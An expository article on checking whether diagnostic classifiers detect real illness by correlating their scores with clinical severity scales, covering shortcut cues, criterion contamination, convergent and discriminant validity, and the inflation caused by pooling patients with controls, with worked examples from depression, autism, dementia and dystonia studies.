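# Checking a diagnostic classifier against independent clinical severity scales

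## What a correlation with severity is supposed to show

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that sorts people into patients and healthy controls using a measurement such as a speech recording or a brain scan. Its developers train it on correctly labelled examples from both groups, then count how often it correctly labels people who were not in the training data. The model nearly always produces a number, called the classifier score, and labels people "patient" if their score passes a cut-off. The score may be a probability of illness or the quantity from which the model computes that probability.

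Clinicians grade how ill a person is with severity scales, which are standard instruments based on interviews, observation, tests or questionnaires. A common check on a classifier is whether people with higher classifier scores are also more severely ill according to one of these scales. This check is appealing because accuracy, the usual measure of success, cannot show what a classifier has detected.

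### What accuracy leaves open

High accuracy shows that something in the input differs between patients and controls, but not what that difference is. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by putting a drainage tube in the chest, so many X-rays of people with the diagnosis contain a tube, and models trained to find collapsed lungs have relied on it. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes this often-cited failure. Such a model could score very well in testing but miss patients who have not yet been treated, the ones a screening tool is meant to find. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting problems of this kind, cites a more extreme case in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fracture labels perfectly.

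The tube is a spurious cue, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in one dataset but is neither part of the condition nor a product of it. A clinically meaningful cue, such as the slowed speech of some depressed people, is part of the condition or results from it. A confound is a variable related to both the classifier score and severity, and it can make the two rise together even when the model has detected no sign of the illness.

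Speech data have the same problem, though it is harder to see. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on five widely used collections of clinical recordings, including a depression benchmark of 275 interviews. With one kind of audio feature, the depression classifier reached a weighted F1 of .74 both on the full recordings and on what remained after the speech was removed. (F1 combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its identifications that are correct, and the weighted form averages this over both groups.) Neither score is impressive, since labelling everyone healthy would score about .66 in a sample with the same proportion of depressed people. Jouaiti and Ma do not claim that all of the performance comes from artefacts, and long pauses may themselves be a symptom. But the result for full recordings alone would have given no reason to suspect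 that a model could do as well without the speech.

### The severity scales

To compare a classifier score with a scale, researchers compute a correlation coefficient, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's version reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's version uses only ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever the two measures put people in the same order. A value near 0 means the two measures show little steady trend together, so knowing one helps little in guessing the other unless they are related in some other way.

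The classifier's output and the severity scale both contain measurement error. If a patient scores 14 on the scale on Monday and 9 on Tuesday with no change in the illness, part of the score is noise. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not measurement error, from 0 to 1. Low reliability in either measure tends to pull the correlation towards zero.

These are the scales that come up most often:

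| Scale | Condition | Who rates | What it grades | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | Depression | The patient, on a form | Eight or nine symptoms over the past two weeks | 0–24 or 0–27, higher is worse |
| Hamilton Depression Rating Scale | Depression | A clinician, from an interview | Mood, guilt, sleep, anxiety, bodily symptoms | 0–52 in the common 17-item form, higher is worse |
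| MMSE (Mini-Mental State Examination) | Cognitive impairment | An examiner, who scores a short test | Orientation, memory, attention, language | 0–30, lower is worse |
| ADOS-2 (Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule) | Autism | A clinician, from a semi-structured session | Social affect; restricted and repetitive behaviours | Higher means more signs of autism |
| UPDRS (Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale) | Parkinson's disease | A clinician, with some questions for the patient | Movement, daily activities, mood and thinking | Higher is worse |
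| PANSS (Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale) | Schizophrenia | A clinician, from an interview | Positive symptoms such as hallucinations, negative symptoms such as flat emotion, general psychopathology | 30–210, higher is worse |

Each PHQ item is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), and two people can reach the same total with quite different symptoms. According to *A Fast and Minimal System to Identify Depression Using Smartphones* (2025), a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more has a sensitivity and specificity of 88% for major depression, meaning that it correctly classifies 88% of people with the disorder and 88% of people without it. The PHQ-8 drops the item on suicidal thoughts, which *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes as a real loss for grading severity, although *HiMA-MDD* (2026) cites a meta-analysis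 in which the two versions screened about equally well. *Enhancing Depression Detection with Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) gives the usual bands for the PHQ-8: minimal up to 4, mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15 and severe from 20.

Higher MMSE scores mean less impairment, so a dementia classifier that works as hoped should correlate *negatively* with the MMSE. Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, count scores above 26 as normal, 20 to 26 as mild impairment, 10 to 20 as moderate dementia and under 10 as severe. The ADOS-2 has different modules for people of different ages and language levels, and raw totals are hard to compare across modules. *Classifying autism in a clinical population based on motion synchrony* therefore correlated its classifier's output with calibrated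 severity scores, which put the modules on a common scale.

A severity score is only an indirect measure of the illness, and it depends partly on who does the rating. Xu, Shao and colleagues (2026), who built a depression detector for prisons in *HMDF-Net*, point out that inmates often hide their feelings on questionnaires in the hope of a reduced sentence or to avoid a psychiatric label. A clinician's rating avoids some of this concealment but depends on the clinician. In *Using AI to Measure Parkinson's Disease Severity at Home* (2023), a model that graded videos of finger tapping, a standard movement test for the disease, did better than non-expert clinicians on most measures but worse than experts.

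### The inference and its gap

The argument from severity has three steps:

1. If the classifier score reflects the condition, sicker patients should get higher scores.
2. Sicker patients do get higher scores.
3. So the classifier score reflects the condition.

In *Support vector machine prediction of individual Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS) scores*, Zhang, Noah and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity with near-infrared light while adults made eye contact with a live partner. They trained a classifier to separate autistic from non-autistic participants, using only the group labels and no ADOS scores. It was right 80.5% of the time. Among the 17 autistic participants, the classifier score correlated .72 with the ADOS. Zhang and colleagues explicitly took this as support for the hypothesis that the classifier had found activity related to the mechanisms behind the symptoms.

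*Multisite functional connectivity MRI classification of autism* reported in 2013 that an autism classifier's score correlated with the ADOS, though only at .13. *Comparator Loss* (2025), on speech in neurological disease, sets two explicit tests for a new severity score: it should separate patients from controls and correlate with existing clinical scores. *Abnormal Head Movements in Neurological Conditions* (2026) concludes that agreement between classification and independent severity scores gives "construct-level coherence".

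Step 1 may not hold, because the algorithm was trained only to classify patients, not to rank them by severity. Some real signs of disease are either present or absent, and a classifier that detected such a sign perfectly might give every patient about the same score, however ill they were. In the head-movement data, the model with the strongest correlation with severity was not the most accurate classifier.

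The larger problem is that step 3 does not follow from the other two. The argument has the form "if A then B; B; therefore A", which fails whenever something other than A also leads to B. Here, a shortcut that happens to track severity would also produce the correlation.

Staff take chest X-rays of the sickest patients in bed, lying down, with a portable machine, while patients who can walk stand for theirs in the radiology department. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* lists the portable supine image among the shortcuts that COVID-era models picked up, and notes that it is "highly correlated with severe disease". A model that detected only the patient's position would therefore give higher scores to sicker people and pass the severity check. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the broader point that scanner, hospital and workflow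 variables may correlate with severity as well as with technical artefacts.

Lima and colleagues trained a classifier on transcripts of people describing a picture, labeled only for whether the speaker had dementia, and found that its predicted probability of dementia rose as MMSE scores worsened. They call this particularly noteworthy because the training never involved severity. But the transcripts also included the examiner's words, and people with worse cognition needed more help: the participant's share of the talk correlated .53 with the MMSE. A classifier that responded to the examiner's prompts would also have given sicker people higher scores. Whether prompting is a spurious cue is debatable, since the illness brings it on, but it depends on the examiner's habits and is distinct from the vague pronouns and narrower vocabulary that Lima and colleagues report as the signs of decline.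 They found that language features computed with and without the examiner's words correlated .98 on average. This makes prompting a much less likely explanation, though the average could hide a larger shift in a few features that the model weighs heavily.

### How much the correlation is worth

A bad proof can still be decent evidence. What matters is how much more probable the correlation is under a meaningful cue than under a shortcut, and dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds that one held beforehand by this ratio gives the odds that one should hold afterwards:

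odds after = odds before × P(correlation, if the cue is meaningful) / P(correlation, if the cue is a shortcut)

In an invented example, a reader thinks a classifier is equally likely to rely on a meaningful cue or on a shortcut, so the odds are 1 to 1. A meaningful cue would produce a correlation with severity 80% of the time, and a shortcut would produce one 50% of the time. Observing a correlation therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which raises the probability of a meaningful cue only from 50% to 1.6/2.6, or about 62%. A sceptic who started at 20% would end at about 29%.

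Suppose the researchers run further checks that most shortcuts would fail, and the classifier passes them. If a classifier relying on a shortcut had only a 10% chance of both producing the correlation and passing the checks, the ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8, and the probability that the classifier uses a meaningful cue rises from 50% to 8/9, about 89%. This assumes that a classifier using a meaningful cue always passes. If the checks wrongly rejected a quarter of such classifiers, the 80% would fall to 60% and the probability would be 86%. Nearly all of the gain comes from making the result hard to get by a shortcut. If the correlation had instead been certain under a meaningful cue, with the shortcut figure still at 50%, the probability would have reached only 67%.

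The 50% is a placeholder for a figure that depends on the particular shortcut. For portable X-rays, the true figure is probably as high as for a real sign of disease, in which case the correlation is no evidence that the model detects the disease. The figure would be low for a microphone that differed between patients and controls but was the same for every patient, provided the researchers compute the correlation among patients only. Assuming that a model uses either a symptom or a shortcut is also a simplification, since it can use both.

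*Atypical connectivity aids conversation in autism* reports a check of this kind. Its classifier separated autistic from non-autistic people by their speech with 74% accuracy, and autistic participants whose speech it scored as more typical showed fewer signs of autism on the ADOS-2 (*r* = −.51). The researchers then ran the same analysis on the experimenter's speech, which should have produced similar results if room noise or the recording equipment had driven the original ones. Accuracy fell to 59%, indistinguishable from chance, and the correlation weakened to −.20. This is useful evidence against shortcuts that would affect both speakers' recordings, but the reported *p*-values imply only about eighteen autistic participants, too few to rule out a moderate correlation in the experimenter's speech.

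Zhang and colleagues also made a comparison that helps check for shortcuts. When the same participants looked at a video of a face instead of a live partner, the correlation with the ADOS was .14. A shortcut tied to the person or the equipment, such as hair that blocks the light, should have shown up in both conditions.

### Criterion, convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning, with tests meant to measure traits nobody could observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, start from the simplest kind of validation, criterion validity. An investigator gives people the test, obtains an independent measure of the thing of interest (the criterion) from the same people, and computes a correlation. The validity is "concurrent" if the investigator takes both measures at about the same time and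 "predictive" if the criterion comes later.

For some uses, the correlation is enough. If a clinic wants a cheap substitute for the PHQ-9, the model's correlation with the PHQ-9 describes how good a substitute it is for people like those in the sample, and how the model works hardly matters. But saying that the model detects *depression* is a claim about a construct, an attribute that people are supposed to have and that is reflected in their test performance. Cronbach and Meehl argue that one correlation cannot support such a claim.

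Their example is an imaginary "test X" that correlates .50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing of a failed exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if X is only used to predict sweating. But if it is used as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, there is another possible explanation, which is that X measures academic ambition. They then imagine that X also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness, with how badly people think under electric shock and, at .68, with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, whereas a measure of ambition would be expected to correlate with both. Anxiety now looks like a much better explanation than ambition. Even so, they write, a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

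Cronbach and Meehl make two other points about tests that apply to classifiers with little change. First, the criterion may be no better than the test. They describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and they see no reason to treat that rating as the truth against which a test should be judged. Severity scales are better than this, but a disagreement between scale and classifier doesn't alone show which is wrong. Second, a test can match group membership too well. Groups overlap on most real traits, so near-perfect separation is a reason for suspicion. Jouaiti and Ma, for example, cite a model that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of a well-known set of recordings.

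Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. They defined convergent validity as agreement between measures of the same trait obtained by methods as different as possible. They placed reliability at the other end of the same continuum, as agreement between measures obtained by methods as similar as possible. A correlation between a brain-based classifier score and a clinician's rating is therefore evidence of convergence, and its value depends on how separate the two methods are. Where the model's input overlaps with the information behind the rating (criterion contamination), some of the agreement results from the overlap alone.

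A measure also needs discriminant validity, which means it should not correlate too highly with measures of things it is supposed to differ from. Campbell and Fiske insist on this because every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. In one of their examples, an experimenter had measured hunger and thirst in rats with two devices, an activity wheel and an obstruction box. Hunger in the wheel correlated .48 with hunger in the box but .87 with thirst in the wheel, about as highly as each wheel measure correlated with a repeat of itself. Much of the wheel score seems to have come from the device rather than from hunger or thirst. A researcher who had computed only the .48 would have seen respectable convergence and missed this problem. Similarly, someone who correlates a speech classifier only with a depression scale will not find out how much of the score comes from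 the recording set-up.

For a classifier, the discriminant check means also correlating the score with other variables, such as another disorder, age, or the length of the recording. A depression score that tracks an anxiety scale as closely as it tracks a depression scale may be detecting general distress. This comparison needs several scales from the same people, such as the compulsion, depression and anxiety scales that Xu and colleagues collected from 76 inmates. Some overlap is normal because related disorders occur together, but the correlation with the intended scale should be clearly the largest. Campbell and Fiske point out that showing a measure has little overlap with the alternatives one tested doesn't support dependable conclusions about the rest.

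## Choosing a scale that is independent of the model

Suppose a psychiatrist interviews a patient and scores the interview on a depression scale, and a researcher then runs a classifier on the transcript. Both scores are based on what the patient said in that interview, so if she played down her symptoms, both may be too low and the correlation between them won't suffer. This overlap between input and rating is called criterion contamination. Psychologists have worried about it since at least 1941, according to Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025). In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, they measured how much difference it makes for language models.

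### When the scale supplied the labels

The overlap is greatest when the training labels come from the severity scale itself. DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews used in much of the research on detecting depression from speech, labels participants as depressed if they scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. A classifier trained on those labels learns to predict whether a person scored at least 10. If it works at all, its output will therefore correlate with the PHQ-8, even if it relies on shortcuts such as the interviewer's prompts.

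This correlation can be large even when the classifier has no information about severity beyond the label. Suppose PHQ-8 totals are normally distributed, 30% of people score above the cut-off for depression, and a classifier outputs 1 for all of them and 0 for everyone else. Its output would correlate .76 with the PHQ-8 totals. A researcher who presented this correlation as validation would only be reporting the classifier's accuracy again.

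The labels don't show whether the classifier's score correctly ranks people on the same side of the cut-off. A classifier trained only on "10 or more" might or might not give higher scores to people with a total of 21 than to people with a total of 12. A severity score from the same form could check this, but it has the same faults as the label. Someone who hid symptoms on the PHQ-8 has both a wrong label and a wrong severity score.

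The problem is harder to notice in autism research. Clinicians often use the ADOS to diagnose autism, so the group labels may already reflect much of the ADOS score. It is safer to take the diagnosis from one source, such as a full clinical assessment, and to measure severity with an instrument that was not used to make the diagnosis.

### When the model receives the answers to the scale

The Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) has ten items, which a clinician scores from 0 to 6 after an interview. In *LLAMADRS*, Kebe, Girard and colleagues (2025) tested 25 openly available language models on 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. In each interview, a trained research assistant asked about the MADRS symptoms and rated the answers. Each model rated each item using the item's definition and the part of the transcript where the patient discussed that symptom. The best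 models' total scores differed from the interviewer's by less than 4 points out of 60 on average.

This is a good result if the aim is to score interviews cheaply. *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026), a study on supporting assessment in clinical trials, reuses the same prompt, an instruction to predict the rating "that the practitioner would likely give". A model that does this well is a second rater of the same interview. Its agreement with the first rater shows that it can apply the scale to a transcript, but not whether it could recognise depression in anything else the patient said.

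The MADRS item "Apparent Sadness" differs from the others because it depends partly on how the patient looks, which the rater could see and the models could not. It was among the hardest items for the models, whose lowest average error was 0.89 points, against 0.39 for reduced appetite. Part of that gap arises because 68% of the appetite ratings were zero, so a model could do well by guessing low. Still, the result for sadness fits the expectation that agreement should fall where the rater has information that the model lacks.

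In *Conversational assessment using artificial intelligence is as clinically useful as depression scales* (Weisenburger, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2024), 393 adults talked to an interviewing bot and filled in a depression questionnaire. The study's model predicted the questionnaire score from the spoken answers, with a correlation of .73. According to Li and colleagues, the bot asked the PHQ-9's questions, so the correlation is between two ways of answering the same questionnaire.

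Weisenburger and colleagues also report that 90% of predictions agreed either with the form or, where the two conflicted, with clinicians. The clinicians reviewed only the cases in which model and form differed meaningfully, so there was no outside check on the cases in which they agreed. If someone concealed their symptoms from both the bot and the form, the case counted as a success.

Some studies use this design deliberately, and it suits their purpose. In *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that administers the PHQ-9 by text or voice, and 132 adults took the questionnaire both from the chatbot and on their own. A clinic can use the comparison to judge whether one version can replace the other. *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* tests a chatbot based on a short version of the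 Beck Depression Inventory, another self-report scale. It compares the chatbot's results with both the PHQ-9 and patients' diagnoses. The diagnoses are the more useful comparison because they can draw on more than a patient's answers to a questionnaire.

### When everyone judges the same text

A rater can work from the same material as the model without using the scale's questions. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2024) used data from 955 people recruited online, about a quarter of whom reported a diagnosis of major depression. Each person wrote at least a paragraph on whether they had been depressed over the past two weeks, then filled in the PHQ-9 in the same survey. GPT-4 estimated the PHQ-9 answers from the essays, and two psychology experts did the same for 209 of the essays.

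GPT-4's totals correlated .80 and .81 with the experts' totals, nearly as high as the experts' correlation with each other (.83). Its correlation with the writers' own PHQ-9 totals was .70. The experts and GPT-4 agreed with one another more than with the people who wrote the essays. The gap was widest for suicidal thoughts, where GPT-4's correlation with the experts was .32 higher than its correlation with the writers. A person can report suicidal thoughts on a form but leave them out of an essay, and the experts and GPT-4 are then likely to both miss them and still agree.

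The .70 is not an independent check either, because the essay and the form came from the same person, within minutes of each other, and covered the same two weeks. Writers were also asked to balance the strength and number of the things they mentioned so that the text would reflect their overall state, which is close to asking for a self-rating in prose.

In social media research, the labels often come from the same material that the model reads. *AI in the Wild* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 studies that predicted depression from posts. Human annotation, based on the text or on forum tags, supplied 76.5% of the labels. Self-report scales supplied 10.3%, and clinicians or medical records 7.4%. Models that classified single posts as depressed or not had an average correlation of .75 with the labels, while models that estimated how severely depressed a *user* was averaged .25.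 Estimating severity is harder, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. But a high correlation with post labels is a poor guide to how well a model would track a person's illness.

### Two interviews with the same people

These studies differ in their participants, models and scales, so comparing their correlations cannot isolate the effect of contamination. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the same people and models and changing only the language the models received.

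The study had 110 participants, recruited at a university. Each participant first filled in questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, and then had a life-history interview with broad questions about education and work, relationships, sleep and eating, health, and plans for the future. A diagnostic interview came directly afterwards. It had ten yes-or-no questions about depression in the past two weeks, nine on symptoms and one on whether the symptoms caused distress or problems. The interview score was the number of "yes" answers. The average score was 1.8, so most participants were not very ill.

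The researchers then gave each transcript to three language models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 70B, and asked whether it contained evidence of each symptom. They call predictions from the diagnostic interview "Mirror" evaluations, because the questions that elicited the language mirror the ones that produced the score. Predictions from the life history are "Non-Mirror". These were the Pearson correlations:

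| Model | Diagnostic interview vs. interview score | Life history vs. interview score | Diagnostic interview vs. PHQ-9 | Life history vs. PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | .90 | .57 | .53 | .55 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .56 | .54 | .49 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | .88 | .63 | .50 | .51 |

The .90 is unsurprising, because when a participant said "yes", the interviewer wrote down a 1 and the model found the same "yes" in the transcript. Li and colleagues argue that such a figure measures reliability, since the model is acting as a second scorer of one interview. The diagnostic interview outperformed the life history by .25 to .34 when checked against the interview score, but this advantage disappeared when the check was against the PHQ-9, which participants had filled in separately.

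Some arithmetic helps to show why. The PHQ-9 correlated .58 with the interview score. Suppose the predictions from the diagnostic interview were simply a noisy copy of that score, with errors unrelated to the PHQ-9. Their correlation with the PHQ-9 should then be the product of the two correlations:

.90 × .58 = .52

The observed figure for GPT-4 Turbo was .53, so the predictions did about as well as a noisy copy would. The same reasoning gives a very different result for the life history. If those predictions were linked to the PHQ-9 solely through the interview score, the correlation should have been

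.57 × .58 = .33

and it was .55. The life-history predictions apparently shared something with the PHQ-9 that the ten yes-or-no answers missed.

For the PHQ-9 comparison, the researchers prompted the models again, this time with the nine PHQ-9 items and their response options. The .53 and .55 therefore seem to describe different predictions from the .90 and .57, so the products are only rough benchmarks, and the close match between .52 and .53 could be partly luck. The conclusion about the life history is more secure. If predictions were linked to the PHQ-9 only through the interview score, they would need to correlate .55/.58 = .95 with that score to reach .55 with the PHQ-9. Even the predictions made from the diagnostic interview itself reached only .90.

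The life history and the PHQ-9 may both reflect depression, but this is hard to establish. The correlations among the life-history predictions, the interview score and the PHQ-9 were all between .55 and .58, as one might expect from three imperfect measures of the same thing. A count of ten yes-or-no answers is also fairly crude and could easily miss something real. But general distress could produce the same pattern, and so could a person's habits of self-description, since all three measures rest on what one person reported in one visit.

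Li and colleagues found that both kinds of prediction also correlated moderately to strongly with questionnaires on anxiety and post-traumatic stress. They cite negative correlations with life satisfaction and emotional stability as evidence of discriminant validity, but both qualities are close to the opposite of distress, so the correlations are not the low ones that Campbell and Fiske's test requires.

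The diagnostic interview's advantage may not have vanished completely. Its Spearman correlations with the PHQ-9 were higher than the life history's for every model (.61, .62 and .58 versus .55, .53 and .47). But with 108 completed PHQ-9 forms, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .53 runs from about .38 to .65, which is too wide to establish either a tie or a small lead. It is safe to conclude only that most of a large advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the comparison scale.

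The life history was not fully separate from the diagnostic interview either, because it included direct questions about sleep and appetite, which are symptoms of depression. Li and colleagues checked whether this mattered by leaving each symptom out of the totals in turn. Dropping sleep lowered the correlation by about .04, and dropping appetite hardly changed it. This is only partly reassuring, because the participants' remarks about sleep remained in the transcript, and the models' main evidence for *fatigue* was the answer to a question about sleep quality.

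Still, a correlation of .57 is respectable for predictions from a conversation that was mostly about other things. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model predicted 348 people's answers to a depression questionnaire from their Facebook updates, with a correlation of .37. They treat any correlation above .30 as strong when the two methods really differ. Their own two interviews differ less than that standard assumes because the same person gave both in one session, which may explain part of the gap between .37 and .57.

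### When the scores come from the same papers

Contamination can also occur outside language. *Abnormal Head Movements in Neurological Conditions*, which presented its agreement with severity as a sign of coherence, concerns cervical dystonia, a disorder in which involuntary contractions of the neck muscles twist or tilt the head. The researchers built their dataset from published papers, using two language models to extract measurements of head movement, such as amplitude and frequency, and patients' scores on clinical scales.

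The classifiers used the measurements to predict which types of movement were present, such as turning or sideways tilting, not to separate patients from healthy people. For severity, the researchers divided each clinical score by its scale's maximum and averaged the results for each paper, giving an index from 0 to 1. Across the 24 papers with both measurements and clinical scores, the average predicted probability of the movement types correlated .53, .58 or .76 with the index, depending on the classifier.

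The index and the model's inputs therefore come from the same published descriptions. This does not necessarily invalidate the comparison, because a measured head angle and a clinician's rating are different information even when one paper reports both. A more serious problem is that the most common scale in the dataset, the Toronto Western Spasmodic Torticollis Rating Scale, adds up how far the head turns, tilts and bends. A patient with several types of movement gets a higher total almost by definition, and the average probability also rises with the number of types.

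The way the researchers handled missing data makes this worse. When a paper gave no amplitude, for example, they filled in the median for the same type of movement. A classifier could then partly work out the movement type, the very thing it was supposed to predict, from the filled-in number. The correlation may mean little more than that papers describing several kinds of movement also report higher scores on scales that count them.

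The researchers had outside data from 30 patients in Tokyo whom a neurologist had rated from video. They used this cohort only to compare the share of patients in each severity band with the share of cases from the literature. The severe band held 6.7% of both groups (two patients in Tokyo), while the moderate band held 90% of the Tokyo patients and 56.5% of the cases from the literature. They could have learned much more by running the classifiers on the Tokyo patients' own measurements and correlating the output with the neurologist's ratings.

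### Making the choice

Whether a scale is independent depends on the model's input. If the input is a brain scan or data from a walking sensor, a self-report form such as the PHQ-9 overlaps with it very little. If the input is a person's own account of their mood, the form is a second account from the same person. A clinician's rating is then the better choice, provided it also draws on observation, medical records or a relative's report. For a model that analyses facial video, the self-report form may be the better choice, because a clinician judges sadness partly from the same facial expressions.

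Forms are cheap but easy to falsify, while clinician ratings take time and training. Kebe and colleagues' raters had to reach a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of .80 on each item before they could rate alone. A study that can use only one scale should usually pick the one whose source of information differs most from the model's input.

Raters should not know the classifier score, which is easy to arrange if they finish before anyone runs the model. Ideally, they should not know the diagnosis either. A rater who knows that someone is a patient may treat an ambiguous remark as a symptom, which raises the correlation across patients and controls. Even with both precautions, the ratings are not fully independent if the rater works from the same recording as the model. It is best to have a second clinician conduct a separate interview. An easier option is to divide a single visit, as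 Li and colleagues did, and give the model one part while the rater scores the other. In their study the interviewer had apparently heard the life history before scoring the symptoms, though with yes-or-no answers this could not have affected the scores much. If clinicians settle disagreements between a model and a form, they should also review a random sample of the agreements.

The scale and the model's input should cover the same stretch of the illness, and scales differ in the period they cover. The MADRS, for example, covers the past week and the PHQ-9 the past two weeks. Li and colleagues found that many of the models' false alarms in the life histories came from distress that had since passed. Such errors lower the correlation even though the model has detected something real. But if the scale and the input are collected in one sitting, a bad night's sleep or an awkward interviewer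 can affect both. For depression, a gap of a few days is probably a sensible compromise. Dementia changes more slowly, so a gap of some weeks does less harm. In either case, the paper should report the gap and whether anyone started or changed treatment during it.

A total score suits a claim about the illness as a whole. For a narrower claim, such as that a model detects slowed movement, a movement subscale is a more specific test, and the model should do worse on subscales for unrelated symptoms. A subscale is usually less reliable than the total, however, because it has fewer items. Subscales also help when the model's input overlaps with part of the scale. If the input includes direct answers about sleep, researchers can compute the total with and without the sleep item, though those answers may still influence predictions about other symptoms.

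Using more than one scale helps mainly when the scales work differently. A PHQ-9 and a clinician's rating from a separate interview have different weaknesses, so a model whose results agree with both is less likely to depend on a flaw in either. A second self-report form with nearly the same questions adds much less. Adding a clinician's rating from another day would have strengthened Li and colleagues' test.

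Using several scales also gives researchers more chances of a false positive. With five unrelated scales and the usual 5% significance threshold, the probability of at least one is 1 − .95⁵, or about 23%. Scales for the same illness are related, which lowers the figure, but it stays above 5%. Before they see any results, the researchers should therefore specify the main scale, its version, whether they will use the total or a subscale, the permitted time gap and the type of correlation. The type of correlation can change the conclusion. In Li and colleagues' data, the two interviews appear to correlate about equally well with the PHQ-9 when measured by Pearson correlations, but not by Spearman correlations.

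The cervical dystonia study shows why readers need to see every comparison. Its method specifies six correlations per classifier, one for each of five movement types and one for the average, but the results list only three for each of three classifiers. All nine are significant.

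## Computing the correlation among patients, not across groups

Correlating the classifier score with severity across everyone in the study is nearly useless as a check, because the sample includes healthy controls. Patients have higher severity scores than controls because they are ill, and higher classifier scores because the developers trained the classifier that way. The two measures therefore rise together across the whole sample for any classifier that separates patients from controls, even one that detects only which microphone the clinic used. The within-patient-group correlation, computed among diagnosed patients only, removes this difference between the groups.

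### What pooling adds

Suppose a study has equal numbers of patients and controls, and the classifier score and severity scale each have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Let *r* be the correlation between the two measures within each group. On average, patients exceed controls by *a* on the classifier score and by *b* on the severity scale.

A correlation is the covariance of two measures (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by both standard deviations. In the pooled sample, patients lie on average *a*/2 above the overall mean classifier score and *b*/2 above the overall mean severity, and controls lie the same distances below. Multiplying the two distances gives *ab*/4 in both groups, since two negatives make a positive. This amount adds to the covariance of *r* that already exists within the groups. The gap also widens the spread, so the variance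 of the classifier score grows from 1 to 1 + *a*²/4 and the variance of severity from 1 to 1 + *b*²/4. The result is:

pooled correlation = (*r* + *ab*/4) / √((1 + *a*²/4)(1 + *b*²/4))

If *a* = 2 (about 84% accuracy with normally distributed scores), *b* = 3, and the score is unrelated to severity within each group (*r* = 0), the pooled correlation is 1.5/√(2 × 3.25) = .59. A real correlation of .30 within the groups would raise this only to .71. If sicker people within each group got lower scores, with *r* at −.30, the pooled correlation would still be .47.

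For groups of unequal size, the ¼ becomes *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of patients. With 10% patients and the same *a* and *b*, the correlation falls from .59 to .34, although the patients and the classifier have not changed. *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data* (Almeida-de-Macedo, Ransom and colleagues, 2013) gives the general formula for any number of groups. In one of the paper's simulations, which concerned gene activity, the pooled correlation was always below −.80, even when the correlation within every group was as high as .9.

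Switching to ranks doesn't solve the problem. If every patient exceeds every control on both measures, and the groups are equally large, Spearman's correlation is about .75 even with no relationship within either group. *The characteristics of brain network in patient with post-stroke depression* (2023) is open to this problem because it computed Spearman correlations between measures of brain connectivity and the Hamilton scale across depressed and non-depressed stroke patients combined. Some of those correlations may hold among the depressed patients, but the pooled figures can't show whether they do.

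A scatterplot with the groups in different colours usually reveals the problem, because the points form two clusters with no slope within either. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* (2023) gives a simulated example in which two groups of 100 have correlations of .01 and .08 separately, but .76 when merged. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) advise reviewers to pay particular attention to correlations reported without a scatterplot.

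### A depression classifier, pooled and unpooled

*Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Sakai and colleagues, 2020) reports both versions of the correlation. The team trained a classifier on brain scans from 713 people, 149 of them with depression, and tested it on people scanned at other sites. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen control, was .74 in both datasets. They measured severity with the Beck Depression Inventory.

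With patients and controls pooled, the classifier's probability of depression correlated with severity at .29 in the first dataset and .32 in the second (both *p*-values were below one in a billion). Among patients only, the correlations were −.07 and .004.

The formula accounts for nearly all of the pooled figures. If scores are normally distributed, an AUC of .74 implies that *a* is about .9. In the second dataset, patients averaged 30.3 on the inventory and controls 7.2, which makes *b* about 2.9. With those values for 185 patients and 264 controls, and assuming no correlation within either group, the formula gives a pooled correlation of about .33. The observed correlation was .32. For the first dataset, the formula gives .26, and the observed correlation was .29. These are approximations, partly because the second AUC includes 72 people who had no inventory scores.

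A small sample can't explain the missing correlation either. With 185 patients, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of .004 runs from about −.14 to .15, so a moderate correlation among patients like these is very unlikely.

Yamashita and colleagues also found that the classifier identified 70% of patients with inventory scores of 20 or less (21 of 30), compared with 72% of all patients. They reasonably conclude that it works for milder depression too. But a classifier score unrelated to severity would produce the same pattern, whether it came from an all-or-nothing sign of depression or from a shortcut.

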